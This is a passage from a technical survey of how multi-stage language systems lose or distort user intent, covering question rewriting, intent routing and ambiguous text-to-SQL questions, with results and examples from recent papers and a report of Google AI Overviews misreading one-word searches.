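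People also add context that a search does not need. Annotators changed "What is the functionalist theory?" to "What is the functionalist theory in sociology?", although the original already found the right passage. About 10% of the retrieval questions were like this. But leaving the same detail out of another question in the same conversation led to an irrelevant passage. How much context a question needs depends partly on the other passages in the collection, which the rewriter does not see.

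More recent work also suggests that a rewrite can preserve a question's meaning and still make it harder to answer. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), human rewrites had this effect for a model that searches in several steps, partly because the model's later sub-questions drifted from the original.

### Training the answering stage on the original question

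In an ordinary pipeline, the answering stage trains only on rewritten questions and never learns to interpret a follow-up itself. ExCorD, the method that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the rewriter during training and then removes it. For each follow-up, the answering model makes one prediction from the original question and conversation, and another from the rewritten question. Training rewards correct answers to both versions and adds a penalty for disagreement:

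penalty = KL(P_original ‖ P_rewritten)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training holds the prediction from the rewritten question fixed and adjusts the prediction from the original question to match it. The model thus learns to treat "When?" as if it were the complete question, and after training it receives the user's own words and the conversation.

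Kim and colleagues compared this with a pipeline and with a single model trained only on original questions. The scores below are F-measures for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on three collections of conversations. CANARD consists of QuAC questions that people have rewritten.

| Approach | QuAC | CANARD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, original questions | 66.5 | 65.8 | 82.8 |
| Rewriter, then answering stage | 65.2 | 66.9 | 81.1 |
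| ExCorD | 67.7 | 68.1 | 83.4 |

The pipeline did worse than the single model on QuAC and CoQA, while ExCorD did best on all three datasets. Adding the rewritten questions to the training data alone lowered the QuAC score from 66.5 to 65.9, so ExCorD's gain seems to come from training the model to give the same answer to the original and rewritten questions.

In a conversation about the band Train and its album *My Private Nation*, the user asked, "Did my private nation have any good singles?" The pipeline's rewriter took "my" as a pronoun and changed the question to "Did Train's private nation have any good singles?" The answering stage could not undo this error and labeled the question unanswerable from the text. ExCorD worked from the original question and found the single "Get to Me".

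Removing the rewriter alone does not prevent misreadings. When a user asked whether "the film" was a success, the single model trained without ExCorD answered about *The Search*, a film in the source text, although the conversation had been about *Red River*. All three collections test reading comprehension, where a model can often answer without understanding the question, so the gains may not carry over to search.

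### Searching with several rewrites

A system can also search with several rewrites instead of relying on one. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) describes MSPA-CQR, which writes three versions of each follow-up question and joins them into one search query. One version is meant to be clear, one to find passages, and one to include words likely to appear in the answer.

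Their main example is a conversation about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The system has just explained that Kelly escaped from his police escort and hid in a shoemaker's shop. The user asks, "Did it say what happened in the shoemakers shop?" The human rewrite replaced "it" with "the Ned Kelly article", although the conversation had never mentioned an article. With that rewrite, the relevant passage ranked only 79th in the search results. One of the machine rewrites added the same phrase, and the passage did not appear in its top 100 results. Joining the three machine rewrites raised the passage to 19th.

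Cao and colleagues attribute the failed search to the phrase "Ned Kelly article." The phrase probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two machine rewrites without it also missed the passage. The interpretation behind the phrase may even have been right, since the user could have meant the source of the answer. In that case, the rewrite would have preserved the user's meaning and still been a poor search query.

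On TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that change topic, the joined query found the relevant passage in the top ten for 63.5% of questions, compared with 57.8% for the best single version. But joining sometimes hurt. In 9.6% of the cases where the joined query missed the passage in the top 100, one of the three versions would have found it on its own.

The training method samples many rewrites of the same question and favors those that agree with the others in their wording, the passages they retrieve or the answers they lead to. If most of the samples share a wrong reading, training may also reinforce it.

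Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CompCQR*, go much further and search with 325 queries. One call to a language model produces a rewritten question and a guessed answer. A second call produces a likely next question and a guessed answer to that. Together with the user's original question, this makes five pieces of text, and the system uses every selection of them in every order, which gives 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 queries. It then merges the results by giving each document the score

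Σ 1 / (s + rank)

where the sum runs over the queries that return the document, and s is a constant that the tests set to 0. A document that comes first for one query and fourth for another therefore scores 1.25. A third call picks the most useful of the leading documents and moves it to the top.

In a timing test on TopiOCQA, CompCQR scored 42.3, compared with 34.6 for an earlier method that used five rewrites. The score is the average of 1/rank for the first relevant document, multiplied by 100. CompCQR took 17.4 seconds per question, and the earlier method took about 4 seconds.

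All the new text in the 325 queries comes from two calls that see the same conversation. If both calls misread the follow-up in the same way, every query except the user's original words contains that mistake. Jang and colleagues estimated that the original words contributed only 1.1 points to the search on average, compared with 16.2 for the guessed answer to the rewritten question. For a follow-up like "When?", giving the original words to a search stage adds almost no search terms, although they could still help a stage that checks the rewrite.

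### Rewrites that fit the context but not the user

A rewrite can fit everything in the context and still change what the user asked for. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter for short-video search in the Chinese app WeChat. The rewriter uses a person's recent searches and viewing to interpret brief queries. The paper distinguishes unsupported additions, which have no basis in the query or the context, from intent drift, in which the context supports the change but the user wants something else. In its example, a user searches for "crepe cake" to watch videos of people eating it, and a rewriter directs the search toward recipes.

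The table shows how often each error occurred among queries that needed a rewrite. WeWrite and AWHCP are earlier rewriting methods, and "2B" means the model has about two billion parameters.

| Rewriter | Unsupported additions | Intent drift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78% | 4.16% |
| WeFair, 2B | 2.43% | 5.36% |
| AWHCP, 2B | 7.28% | 14.88% |
| WeWrite, 2B | 6.39% | 16.45% |

Drift was more common than unsupported additions for every rewriter tested. It is also harder to catch, because a later stage can detect an unsupported addition by comparing the rewrite with the context, but that comparison would not reveal drift. The model that judged these tests could recognize drift because it was also given the user's actions after the search, which no stage has when the query arrives.

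Ren and colleagues attribute much of the drift to training that rewards a rewrite when people watch the videos it leads to. This can favor engaging videos over the ones a user was looking for. WeFair's final training step instead rewards the model only if it exactly reproduces the clearer query the user typed next, or correctly leaves the query unchanged. In a test without one of the earlier training steps, adding a reward based on viewing reduced overall accuracy from 70.35% to 46.14%.

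WeFair also relies only partly on the rewrite. It keeps the original query, uses the rewrite for an additional search and can rank videos by their relevance to both. In a ten-day test on live traffic, users retyped their queries 2.35% less often than with WeWrite. This drop is better evidence than the 2.95% rise in clicks that WeFair interpreted queries better, since people may also click on engaging videos they were not looking for.

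Keeping the original query did not always help. One user was looking for the account of a particular city's education bureau and then typed "education account". WeFair changed this to "Education Bureau video account", without the city's name, and the account dropped out of the top six results. The comparison system had ranked videos from that account first and second.

### Leaving clear questions alone

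Some systems try to avoid bad rewrites by rewriting only the questions that seem ambiguous. In *Detecting Ambiguities to Guide Query Rewrite for Robust Conversations*, Tanjim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a system for an Adobe business assistant. A small classifier sends clear questions straight to the answering stage. Ambiguous ones, such as "How many do I have?" after "What is a segment?", go to a rewriter.

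To show the danger of rewriting every question, they give the example of a user who asks for the ID of "ABC Dataset (created on)". The rewriter removes "(created on)", which is part of the name, and the assistant replies that no such dataset exists. The user then asks, "What are its attributes?" Because the conversation contains no ID, the rewriter treats the dataset's name as its ID. With the classifier, the first question goes through unchanged, the assistant finds the ID, and the rewriter can use it when it rewrites the second question.

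*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) reports a similar loss of detail in math problems. Rewrites that shortened a problem too much left out quantities or conditions, turning right answers into wrong ones. Prompting the rewriter to keep the original phrasing and not shorten the problem made this less common.

The Adobe classifier combines a language model's representation of the question with its length, its readability and the number of words such as "it" and "those". Separate rules detect names without a type, such as an ID that could belong to a dataset or a segment. The classifier was correct on 92.2% of 1,036 test questions, compared with 79.1% for Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model that was given a few examples. After Adobe introduced the system, errors in later steps, such as choosing the right component or writing a database query, fell from 18% to 8%. This was a before-and-after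 comparison, so other changes to the product could explain part of the fall.

The classifier would probably miss the question "How did Phoenix do last quarter?" because it is a complete sentence without a pronoun, and the rules for names check for quotation marks, digits and certain punctuation. Even when the classifier flags a question, the rewriter passes on only one reading.

Predicting whether a rewrite will harm a search seems harder than detecting an incomplete question. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) had a language model rewrite search queries that already stood on their own. Rewriting lowered a standard ranking score by 9.0% for questions about finance and raised it by 5.1% for questions about COVID-19, although there were only 50 of those. It made no clear difference for scientific claims.

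The COVID searches improved when the rewriter replaced terms such as "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", which most of the documents used. In the finance set, the rewriter sometimes added context that wasn't in the query. For example, it turned a personal-finance question about "taking over payments" into one about "e-commerce platforms", and the relevant documents dropped out of the top ten results. Instructing the rewriter to keep technical terms and add no conditions reduced the share of finance queries it harmed from 35.3% to 23.6%.

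Kotte then tried to predict which rewrites would do harm. Rewriting selectively did not reliably beat never rewriting, even with information about the relevant documents that a working system would not have. The wording of a question such as "How many do I have?" shows that something is missing, but the effect of a new search term depends on the words that the documents use.

### When a separate rewriter helps

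Rewriting questions in a separate step can also lead to large gains. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) gave a rewriter background text about each question, after another model had removed the answer from the text. One test used chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 13.9% of the original questions correctly. It answered 37.2% correctly when given the rewritten questions without the background text.

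Across all of Majurski and Matuszek's models and question sets, accuracy averaged 13.5 percentage points higher with the rewritten question alone than with the original question and the background text. The improvement disappeared when they asked a model to rewrite the question and answer it in a single call. They suggest that the two tasks compete for the model's attention.

On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, however, rewriting had no consistent advantage over giving the models the original question and the background text. Much of the rise from 13.9% to 37.2% may therefore come from the information the rewriter added to the questions. Giving the answering model both the rewritten question and the background text raised accuracy less on average, by 8.75 points, but lowered it on fewer sets of questions. This method resembles re-grounding, except that the answering stage gets back the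 source material instead of the user's original words.

The rewriter's prompt also included the correct answer, which a real assistant would not have. Majurski and Matuszek used another model to discard rewrites that gave away more of the answer than the original question did, but knowing the answer can also reveal which reading is right. One of their examples is the question "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sulfide used in?", which could be about the laser's design, purpose or wavelength. The rewriter changed it to ask which part of the electromagnetic spectrum the lasers use. The background text doesn't mention the spectrum, so the rewriter probably took that reading from the answer.

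## Sorting requests by intent and routing them to specialists

Unlike a rewriter, which passes on a sentence, an intent classifier produces only a label from a fixed list, such as "cancel an order", "return an item" or "track a delivery". A router then uses the label to choose what handles the request, such as an agent with its own instructions and tools, a document search or a stored answer.

Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations with Novel Dynamic Routing*, describe a router for customer support at the software company Oracle. It works in four steps:

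1. A language model converts the question and the earlier conversation into a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. The classifier compares this list with a stored one for each intent and gives each intent a similarity score.
3. It keeps the intent with the highest score.
4. If that score is above 0.85, the user gets the stored answer for the intent. If it is 0.5 or lower, the system searches its documents and writes a new answer. For scores in between, it does both, and a language model merges the two answers.

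### What a label leaves out

A label from a list of K intents can carry at most log₂ K bits of information about what the user meant. For 150 intents, that is about 7.2 bits, only enough to identify one entry on the list. A rewritten question can also include a product name, a date or an exclusion.

The system loses less information if it sends the user's message along with the label, because the label then determines only which specialist handles the request. In the Oracle system, a high score determines the whole reply, so details in the user's wording can't change it.

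Suppose an online shopper writes, "Please cancel the headphones I ordered yesterday and return the kettle that came on Monday." The classifier gives "cancel" a probability of 0.52, "return" 0.45 and everything else 0.03 (the numbers are illustrative). The router sends the label "cancel" and the customer's account number to a cancellation agent. The agent finds one unshipped order, which contains only the headphones. It cancels the order and confirms the refund.

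The reply is correct but incomplete. A test that lists one right intent per request might well accept "cancel", and a check of the cancellation agent would show that it canceled the right order. The customer may assume the return is under way until the return deadline has passed. If yesterday's order had also included a phone case, the label would not have included an instruction to keep it.

Unlike the Phoenix question, this request has only one plausible reading, which is that the customer wants both things. A standard classifier can't express this, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Scores of 0.52 and 0.45 could also mean that the request has one purpose and the classifier is unsure which. A classifier that makes a separate yes-or-no judgment for each intent could give both a score of 0.95, but the system would then need a way to carry out both tasks and combine the replies.

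Forwarding the customer's message along with the label would let the cancellation agent notice the kettle. To recover fully, the agent would also need access to the returns system or permission to hand the request back.

### Routing by confidence

The Oracle scores don't have to add up to 1, so "cancel" and "return" could both score above 0.85. But the router uses only the highest score, which measures how closely the request resembles one intent, not whether a second intent fits almost as well.

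Three annotators examined 500 dialogues from the system and found errors in 32. Pattnayak and colleagues attribute 21% of the errors to intent misclassification, which is 7 dialogues, or 1.4% of the sample. In one, a user asked for help integrating an interface "for multi-platform deployment" and got a stock answer about using the interface, because the wording was similar. Another 11 errors occurred in long conversations, and some of these were also misreadings. For example, when a user moved on from a billing question to technical support, the system still assumed the topic was billing.

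Routing improved both accuracy and speed. On 10,000 test questions, the full system was 95% accurate and took 180 milliseconds on average, compared with 91% and 380 milliseconds when it searched and wrote a new answer every time. The mix of questions probably favored routing, since 40% had a suitable stored answer.

The system also adjusts its threshold according to user ratings:

new threshold = old threshold + λ × (share of negative ratings − share of positive ratings)

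Here λ controls the size of each adjustment. If users dislike the stock answer about database costs, the threshold rises and more cost questions go to the document search. This helps only if users notice the problem and their ratings reflect it. The customer with the kettle might rate the cancellation highly, and one Oracle user rated a correct answer poorly because it was slow.

### Do the scores show when a request is mixed?

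In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) tested whether classifiers' probabilities reflect the mixture of purposes in a prompt. They interleaved math problems with programming tasks in five known proportions. If a prompt was 70% math, an ideal classifier would give "math" a probability of 0.7.

All four classifiers use the internal activity of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, as it processes the prompt. Two, VecStat and NormStat, compare simple statistics of this activity with typical values for each intent. The other two are small neural networks trained on labeled examples. The table shows the typical gap between the predicted probability and the true proportion, so lower is better.

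| Classifier | Programming first | Math first |
|---|---|---|
| VecStat, detailed statistics | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| NormStat, overall size of the activity only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Trained network, average over the prompt | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Trained network, last token only | 0.24 | 0.27 |

VecStat followed the proportions best, but it was much worse at telling similar intents apart. In a test that used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to sort math problems into seven areas, the trained network that averages over the prompt was right about 79% of the time across the areas, compared with about 55% for the better of two versions of VecStat. A shop's intents are probably more like the seven areas of math, since "return" and "exchange" are much closer in meaning than math and programming are. So the trained network may classify a shop's requests more accurately but give less useful warnings about mixed ones.

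The prompts were artificial, and the share of the text is an imperfect target. A customer might write four sentences about the headphones and add "and return the kettle" at the end. A model that scored perfectly on this test would give the return a low probability, although the customer wants both tasks done.

Chen, Yang and Hayou also disguised math problems as programming tasks. With the mildest disguise, which mainly changed the vocabulary, the averaging network built on Qwen3-32B recognized only 12% of the problems as math, while NormStat recognized 92%. When the problems looked like bug reports, none of these lightweight classifiers recognized more than 0.2%. GPT-5, which read the prompts and named the intent directly, recognized 64%. As in the Oracle example, a router can send a request to the wrong place because of familiar vocabulary.

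### When Google treated searches as commands

In May 2026, Google responded to some one-word searches as if they were commands instead of defining the word. A search for "disregard" produced "Understood. Message disregarded", according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026). Words such as "ignore", "stop" and "remember" had a similar effect. The replies came from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results.

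A Google spokesperson told MacRumors that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that the problem was unrelated to the Search changes Google had announced that week. In late June, MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) reported that Google's head of search had confirmed that AI Overviews treated "ignore" as a command.

Neither explanation includes a separate intent classifier. A single model that receives its instructions and the user's search in the same prompt could make this mistake without any routing, so the episode is evidence of a misread intent but not of a faulty classifier.

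Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* reported that Google's usual definition box had disappeared. Users could still find a dictionary entry by scrolling past the AI reply and a large blank space, because Google also showed its ordinary results.

The problem also occurred with searches that weren't commands. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, June 2026) described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, and got the reply "the feeling is mutual". Mehta tried the same search and got similar replies, again with ordinary results about the phrase's meaning underneath.

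### Returning several intents

A classifier can also return several possible intents. *MAFA* (Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem, 2025) describes a system that labels customer messages at JPMorgan Chase. Four language-model agents suggest intents, and another agent combines their suggestions into a ranked list with confidence scores. For the message "card", the list includes activating a card, replacing one and learning about card benefits.

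On the bank's own data, which has 150 intents, the system's first choice was right for 83.7% of messages, and the right intent was among its top five for 92.7%. Passing on only the first choice would therefore lose the right intent for the 9% of messages where it ranked second to fifth. A later stage could recover some of these if it had more information, such as whether the bank had just sent the customer a new card.

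Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings. The accuracy figures are based on one right label per message, but before the bank introduced the system, its human annotators agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

The system accepts about 95% of its labels automatically, flagging some of them for later checks, and sends the rest to people. In the tests, it averaged 20.5 seconds per message, compared with 13.5 for a single agent. That is acceptable for labeling a backlog but slow for routing a live conversation.

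A ranked list doesn't show whether its entries are alternatives or separate tasks. Someone who types "card" probably wants one thing, but the shop customer wants both a cancellation and a return. Hegazy and colleagues found that 27% of the misclassified messages had more than one legitimate intent, but they leave handling them to future work.

### When the request becomes clear only later

Sometimes the first message doesn't contain enough information to route it well. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested a router that can change its decision as a conversation develops. It labels requests by difficulty instead of purpose. A simple request goes to a standard agent, and a complex one goes to a more careful workflow. That workflow can point out conflicts to the customer, and it rechecks every change to the shop's records before making it. The request about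 the headphones and the kettle would count as complex because it involves two tasks.

The router runs again after each customer message until it labels the conversation "complex", which then stays in the careful workflow. Both workflows receive the whole conversation, so the label doesn't replace the customer's words.

Chen, Liu and Yu used 114 retail tasks with customers played by a language model. They ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. Before testing the router, they had a model read the standard agent's transcripts, and it identified 61 tasks in which instructions, records or actions conflicted. The table separates these from the other 53 tasks.

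| Customer model and agent model | Conflict tasks passed, standard → routed | Other tasks passed, standard → routed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

Routing helped with the conflict tasks in all three setups, but with ChatGPT 5.5 the total fell from 96 to 89. The whole decline came from the 53 other tasks. Chen, Liu and Yu suggest that routine tasks can dilute the benefit, but dilution can't turn a gain into a loss. They report that the router sent none of those 53 tasks to the careful workflow, so the standard agent should have handled them in both versions. Variation between runs may explain part of the drop, and that possibility also makes the gains of four to eight tasks less certain.

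In the first setup, the router chose the careful workflow in only 29 of the 244 runs of conflict tasks. In most conflict tasks, the request looked routine at first and the difficulty appeared later. A customer might refer to "my default address" or "that order", and the agent couldn't identify the address or order until it had fetched the records. In other cases, the records showed that an item was out of stock, or the customer changed the request just before the agent acted.

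In the airline conflict tasks, by contrast, the router chose the careful workflow in all 80 runs, 49 times after the first message and 31 times later. Many customers in these tasks said right away that they wanted to change several bookings, or to cancel one and book another.

A triage agent, which forwards each message to a team, may not be able to correct a wrong choice. If it also can't ask the customer a question, it must rely on the message and any records it can fetch, but it can still account for its uncertainty. Suppose the wrong specialist delays the customer by 20 minutes and a general desk by 6, both compared with the right specialist. The agent should then choose a specialist only if the chance of being wrong is below 6/20, or 30%. If "cancel" has a probability of 0.52, the chance of being wrong is 48%, so the agent should send the message to the general desk.

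Triage also depends on company rules that a language model is unlikely to have learned in training. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) tested a method of improving prompts on public benchmarks and five business tasks, including a customer-support triage agent. A second model runs the agent on example cases, studies the worst results and revises the agent's instructions. When GPT-5 did this without tools for inspecting the failures, the method remained competitive on the public benchmarks but did much worse on specialized business tasks. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had already learned the patterns in the public benchmarks.

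### How much survives two stages

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information each stage of an intent system loses. The system infers what someone wants from their actions on a website or in an app, without a typed request. The first stage summarizes each action and the screen where it happened. The second combines the summaries into a statement of the user's intent, such as booking a Friday flight to Los Angeles.

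They divided each true intent into separate facts, such as the destination and the day, and checked which ones survived. On a set of website tasks, the summaries left out 16% of the facts, and the second stage dropped 18% of the rest:

(1 − 0.16) × (1 − 0.18) = 0.84 × 0.82 ≈ 0.69

Of every 100 facts, about 16 never reached the second stage, another 15 reached it but were left out of the final statement, and 69 appeared in the final statement. A better second stage could keep the 15, but it could not reliably recover the 16 unless it also received the original screens. The main results list a higher survival rate for the same system, 74.6%, possibly because the averaging was different.

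The system still kept more facts than the same small model in a single step. The single-step versions kept 64.7% when prompted to reason through the actions and 67.1% after additional training. The two-stage system also had a higher F-measure than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model (75.2 against 73.0). These models date from 2024, so newer ones may gain less from the split.

Cohen and colleagues also tried to stop the first stage from settling on an intent too early. When they asked for detailed summaries, the model often guessed at the user's overall goal, which could mislead the second stage. So they gave the model a separate field for guesses and deleted it before passing on the summaries. Allowing free-form summaries instead lowered the F-measure from 75.2 to 73.1. This is weak evidence for the separate field, because scores varied by about 1.6 points when they repeated the scoring,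 and the free-form version also removed the rest of the summaries' structure.

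## Turning ambiguous questions into database queries

Many companies keep their data in databases that people query in SQL, the standard database language. A text-to-SQL system lets people ask in ordinary language instead. Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *The Death of Schema Linking?*, describe the usual stages:

1. The selection stage chooses the tables and columns that seem relevant to the question.
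2. The writing stage produces an SQL query from the question and the selected tables and columns.
3. The correction stage runs the query and revises it if the database reports an error.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, give the example "return the rating of each hotel". Their database stores both a star rating and a guest review score for each hotel, and the user could want either or both. A query for either rating is valid SQL and returns a table with one row per hotel. The database reports an error if a query names a column that doesn't exist, but it has no information about which rating the user meant.

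### Why running a query doesn't catch a wrong reading

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, measured how much the correction stage helps on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions about realistic databases with reference queries. When a query failed to run, the model received the error message and had up to two chances to repair it. These repairs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the Qwen and Llama models. The system did not change queries that ran, so it could not repair a misreading like the one in the hotel example.

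More queries can run without many more returning the correct result. *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) tested a model on 96 BIRD questions, giving it either the full list of tables and columns or a selection from it. With the selection, 90 queries ran, compared with 81 with the full list, but only 35 returned the correct result, compared with 33.

Some answers that benchmarks count as wrong come from reasonable readings of the question. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists 44 cases of ambiguous questions in its error analysis. For "Fresno schools", the reference query selected schools in Fresno County, while the model's query selected schools in the city of Fresno. In 20 of the 44 cases, the question left the form of the output open, such as whether to give a ratio as a percentage.

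### When the selection stage drops a column

Suppose the selection stage takes "rating" to mean stars and passes on only the columns for hotel names and stars. The writing stage usually still receives the user's question, so this pipeline already includes re-grounding. But the word "rating" doesn't show that the database also has guest scores, so the writing stage would need the full list of columns to recover that reading.

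The correction stage often has the same problem. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) found that this stage seldom recovered from a missing table or column, because its edits could not add anything the selection stage had left out.

Maamari and colleagues measured how often this loss occurs by comparing several selection methods on BIRD questions. They treated the columns in each reference query as the ones the system needed.

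| Selection method | Questions that keep every needed column | Share of passed-on columns that are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.6% |
| Judge each column separately | 88.8% | 67.2% |
| Choose tables, then columns within them | 77.4% | 9.8% |

With the strictest method, later stages could match the reference query on at most about 77% of questions. Larger databases make column selection harder. *APEX-SQL* (2026) reports that one earlier method kept every needed column for only 35% of questions on databases averaging more than 800 columns.

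These figures probably understate the loss for ambiguous questions. If the reference query for the hotel question uses stars, a selection that drops the guest scores counts as perfect.

### Should strong models skip selection?

Maamari and colleagues argue that a strong model should receive every table and column if they fit in its context. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B did better with some methods of selecting a subset first, but stronger ones such as Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with all of them. Their best system scored 67.3% without selection and 62.6% when it chose tables and then columns. The test had only about 150 questions, so the difference is about seven questions.

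Judging each column separately kept more of the needed columns than choosing tables first, but it lowered the same system's score further, to 55.8%. Missing columns therefore can't fully explain the drop.

In Beskorovainyi's larger test, selection also had no significant benefit for any of the open models. A method that matched words in the question with table and column names lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 4.2 points. However, five of the eleven databases had six tables or fewer, so there was often little to leave out.

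Other results favor narrowing the choice. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) tested a pipeline that divides a database into smaller parts and retrieves the relevant ones. Out of 767 questions, it got 74 right that the ordinary pipeline had gotten wrong, and got 42 wrong that the ordinary pipeline had gotten right. Almost all of those 42 errors came from removing a required table or retrieving the wrong part. *ProSPy* (2026), which narrows the choice in several steps, found that selection errors were less common than errors in later stages for both models it tested.

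Maamari and colleagues acknowledge that selection is also unavoidable when a database is too large for the model's context. The selection stage can still leave an ambiguity open. *EviLink* (2026) instructs this stage to keep any column that any plausible query could need, and the system keeps undecided columns by default. For the hotel question, that should preserve both ratings, but a writing stage that produces only one query would still have to choose between them.

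### Listing the readings before writing any SQL

Saparina and Lapata designed a pipeline to prevent this early commitment. It has three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, receives the question and the database and lists every reading it can find. It tends to list only the most obvious ones, which Saparina and Lapata call default readings. For the hotel question, one might be "How many stars were assigned to each hotel?"
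2. A version of the same model with extra training receives the question, the database and the default readings. It adds any that are missing, such as "How did the customers review each hotel?", or reports that the list is complete.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model specialized in code, translates each reading into SQL. If two queries return the same result, the system can remove one as a duplicate.

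Training the second step required examples of missing readings. To find them, Saparina and Lapata translated the default readings for each training question into SQL, ran the queries and compared the results with those of the reference queries. If a reference query's result had no match, they counted its reading as missing and trained the model to produce it.

They tested the method on two collections of ambiguous questions. AmbiQT alters existing databases so that a question fits two columns (such as "singer" and "performer"), two tables or two ways of combining tables. Ambrosia uses different databases and includes vague questions and questions that can be parsed in more than one way. The extra training used only AmbiQT-style questions, so the Ambrosia results show how well the method transfers.

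The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method found at least one correct query, or all of them.

| Method | AmbiQT, at least one | AmbiQT, all | Ambrosia, at least one | Ambrosia, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a model to write SQL directly | 62.3 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 0.9 |
| Train a model to write SQL directly | 82.1 | 63.2 | 38.0 | 0.4 |
| Default readings, then SQL | 81.8 | 26.0 | 81.9 | 16.9 |
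| Default and added readings, then SQL | 92.3 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 18.8 |
| Correct readings supplied, then SQL | – | – | 75.2 | 49.0 |

Writing out the readings first helped considerably on Ambrosia, but part of the gain came from using a stronger model to write the SQL. Saparina and Lapata used a 32B model for that step, while the direct methods used the 8B model for the whole task. When they replaced the 32B model with a 7B version, their method still found every correct query for 10.9% of questions, compared with 0.9% for direct prompting.

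The step that adds missing readings raised full coverage by 27 points on AmbiQT but by only 2 on Ambrosia. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to AmbiQT. When the model instead reviewed and corrected its own default readings, it removed valid readings, and full coverage on Ambrosia fell from 16.9% to 5.9%.

Many of the remaining failures happen when the SQL is written, after the readings have been listed. Even with the correct readings supplied, the SQL writer produced all the right queries for only 49% of questions. It was also less likely to produce at least one right query than in the full method, probably because the full method often lists the same reading in several wordings, and each wording is another chance to get the query right.

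The staged method lost its advantage over writing SQL directly when the direct model was trained on similar questions. After training on part of Ambrosia, the direct model found every correct query for 66.4% of 131 held-out questions. The staged method, with its second step trained on the same part, did so for 30.5%. Saparina and Lapata found that the staged method's SQL writer had mistranslated some correct readings, possibly because it had never learned the dataset's conventions.

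The design therefore delays choosing a reading, but only among those on the list. The SQL writer translates each listed reading separately and has no step for adding a missing one.

### Readings that the list leaves out

In *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity*, Jiang, Mitsopoulou and colleagues (2026) retested Saparina and Lapata's method against beam search, which keeps several high-scoring partial queries as a model writes. They also tested their own method, SchemaBeam. The table shows how often both readings of a question appeared among the first five queries. Beam search and SchemaBeam used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

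| Type of ambiguity | Beam search | Saparina and Lapata | SchemaBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns fit | 16.4% | 38.8% | 44.5% |
| Two tables fit | 23.8% | 36.7% | 54.5% |
| Two ways to combine tables | 40.3% | 6.1% | 76.6% |
| Vague question (Ambrosia) | 6.3% | 19.6% | 19.2% |

Saparina and Lapata's method did well on vague questions but much worse than beam search when there were two ways to combine tables. A likely reason is that one stage passes ordinary English sentences to the next, and the same sentence may describe two queries that differ only in which table supplies a value.

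The beam search results show why generating more queries doesn't necessarily reveal a second reading. "Show German books" could mean books by German authors or books from German publishers. The model chooses between these readings when it names the table to join with the books table. If it gives "author" nearly all the probability there, "publisher" will rarely appear in the generated queries.

SchemaBeam raises the scores of tables and columns whose names are close in meaning to the model's favorite:

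new score = old score + α × (top score − second score) × similarity to the favorite

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and α is set below 1, so the increase is always smaller than the gap between the top two scores. The top-scoring option therefore stays first, but a related option such as "publisher" is more likely to appear in another query. The method took about 10% longer than ordinary beam search.

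A list of whole readings also grows quickly when a question has several ambiguities. A system can avoid this by recording the choices for each phrase separately, as in Kim, Barker and Porter's packed representation.

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, compared ways of handling ambiguity on realistic questions about six databases, such as "How many GitHub issues are opened in 2025?", where the count may or may not include reopened issues. With OpenAI's o4-mini, a system that listed complete interpretations of the question produced the intended result in 28.9% of tasks, compared with 42.4% for one that resolved each ambiguous phrase separately. The two did about equally well on questions with only one ambiguity.

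Hu and colleagues also scored the detection of ambiguities separately from the writing of SQL.

| Model | Found every ambiguity and reading | Correct SQL once the ambiguities were resolved | Correct from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 67.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4% | 65.3% | 44.1% |
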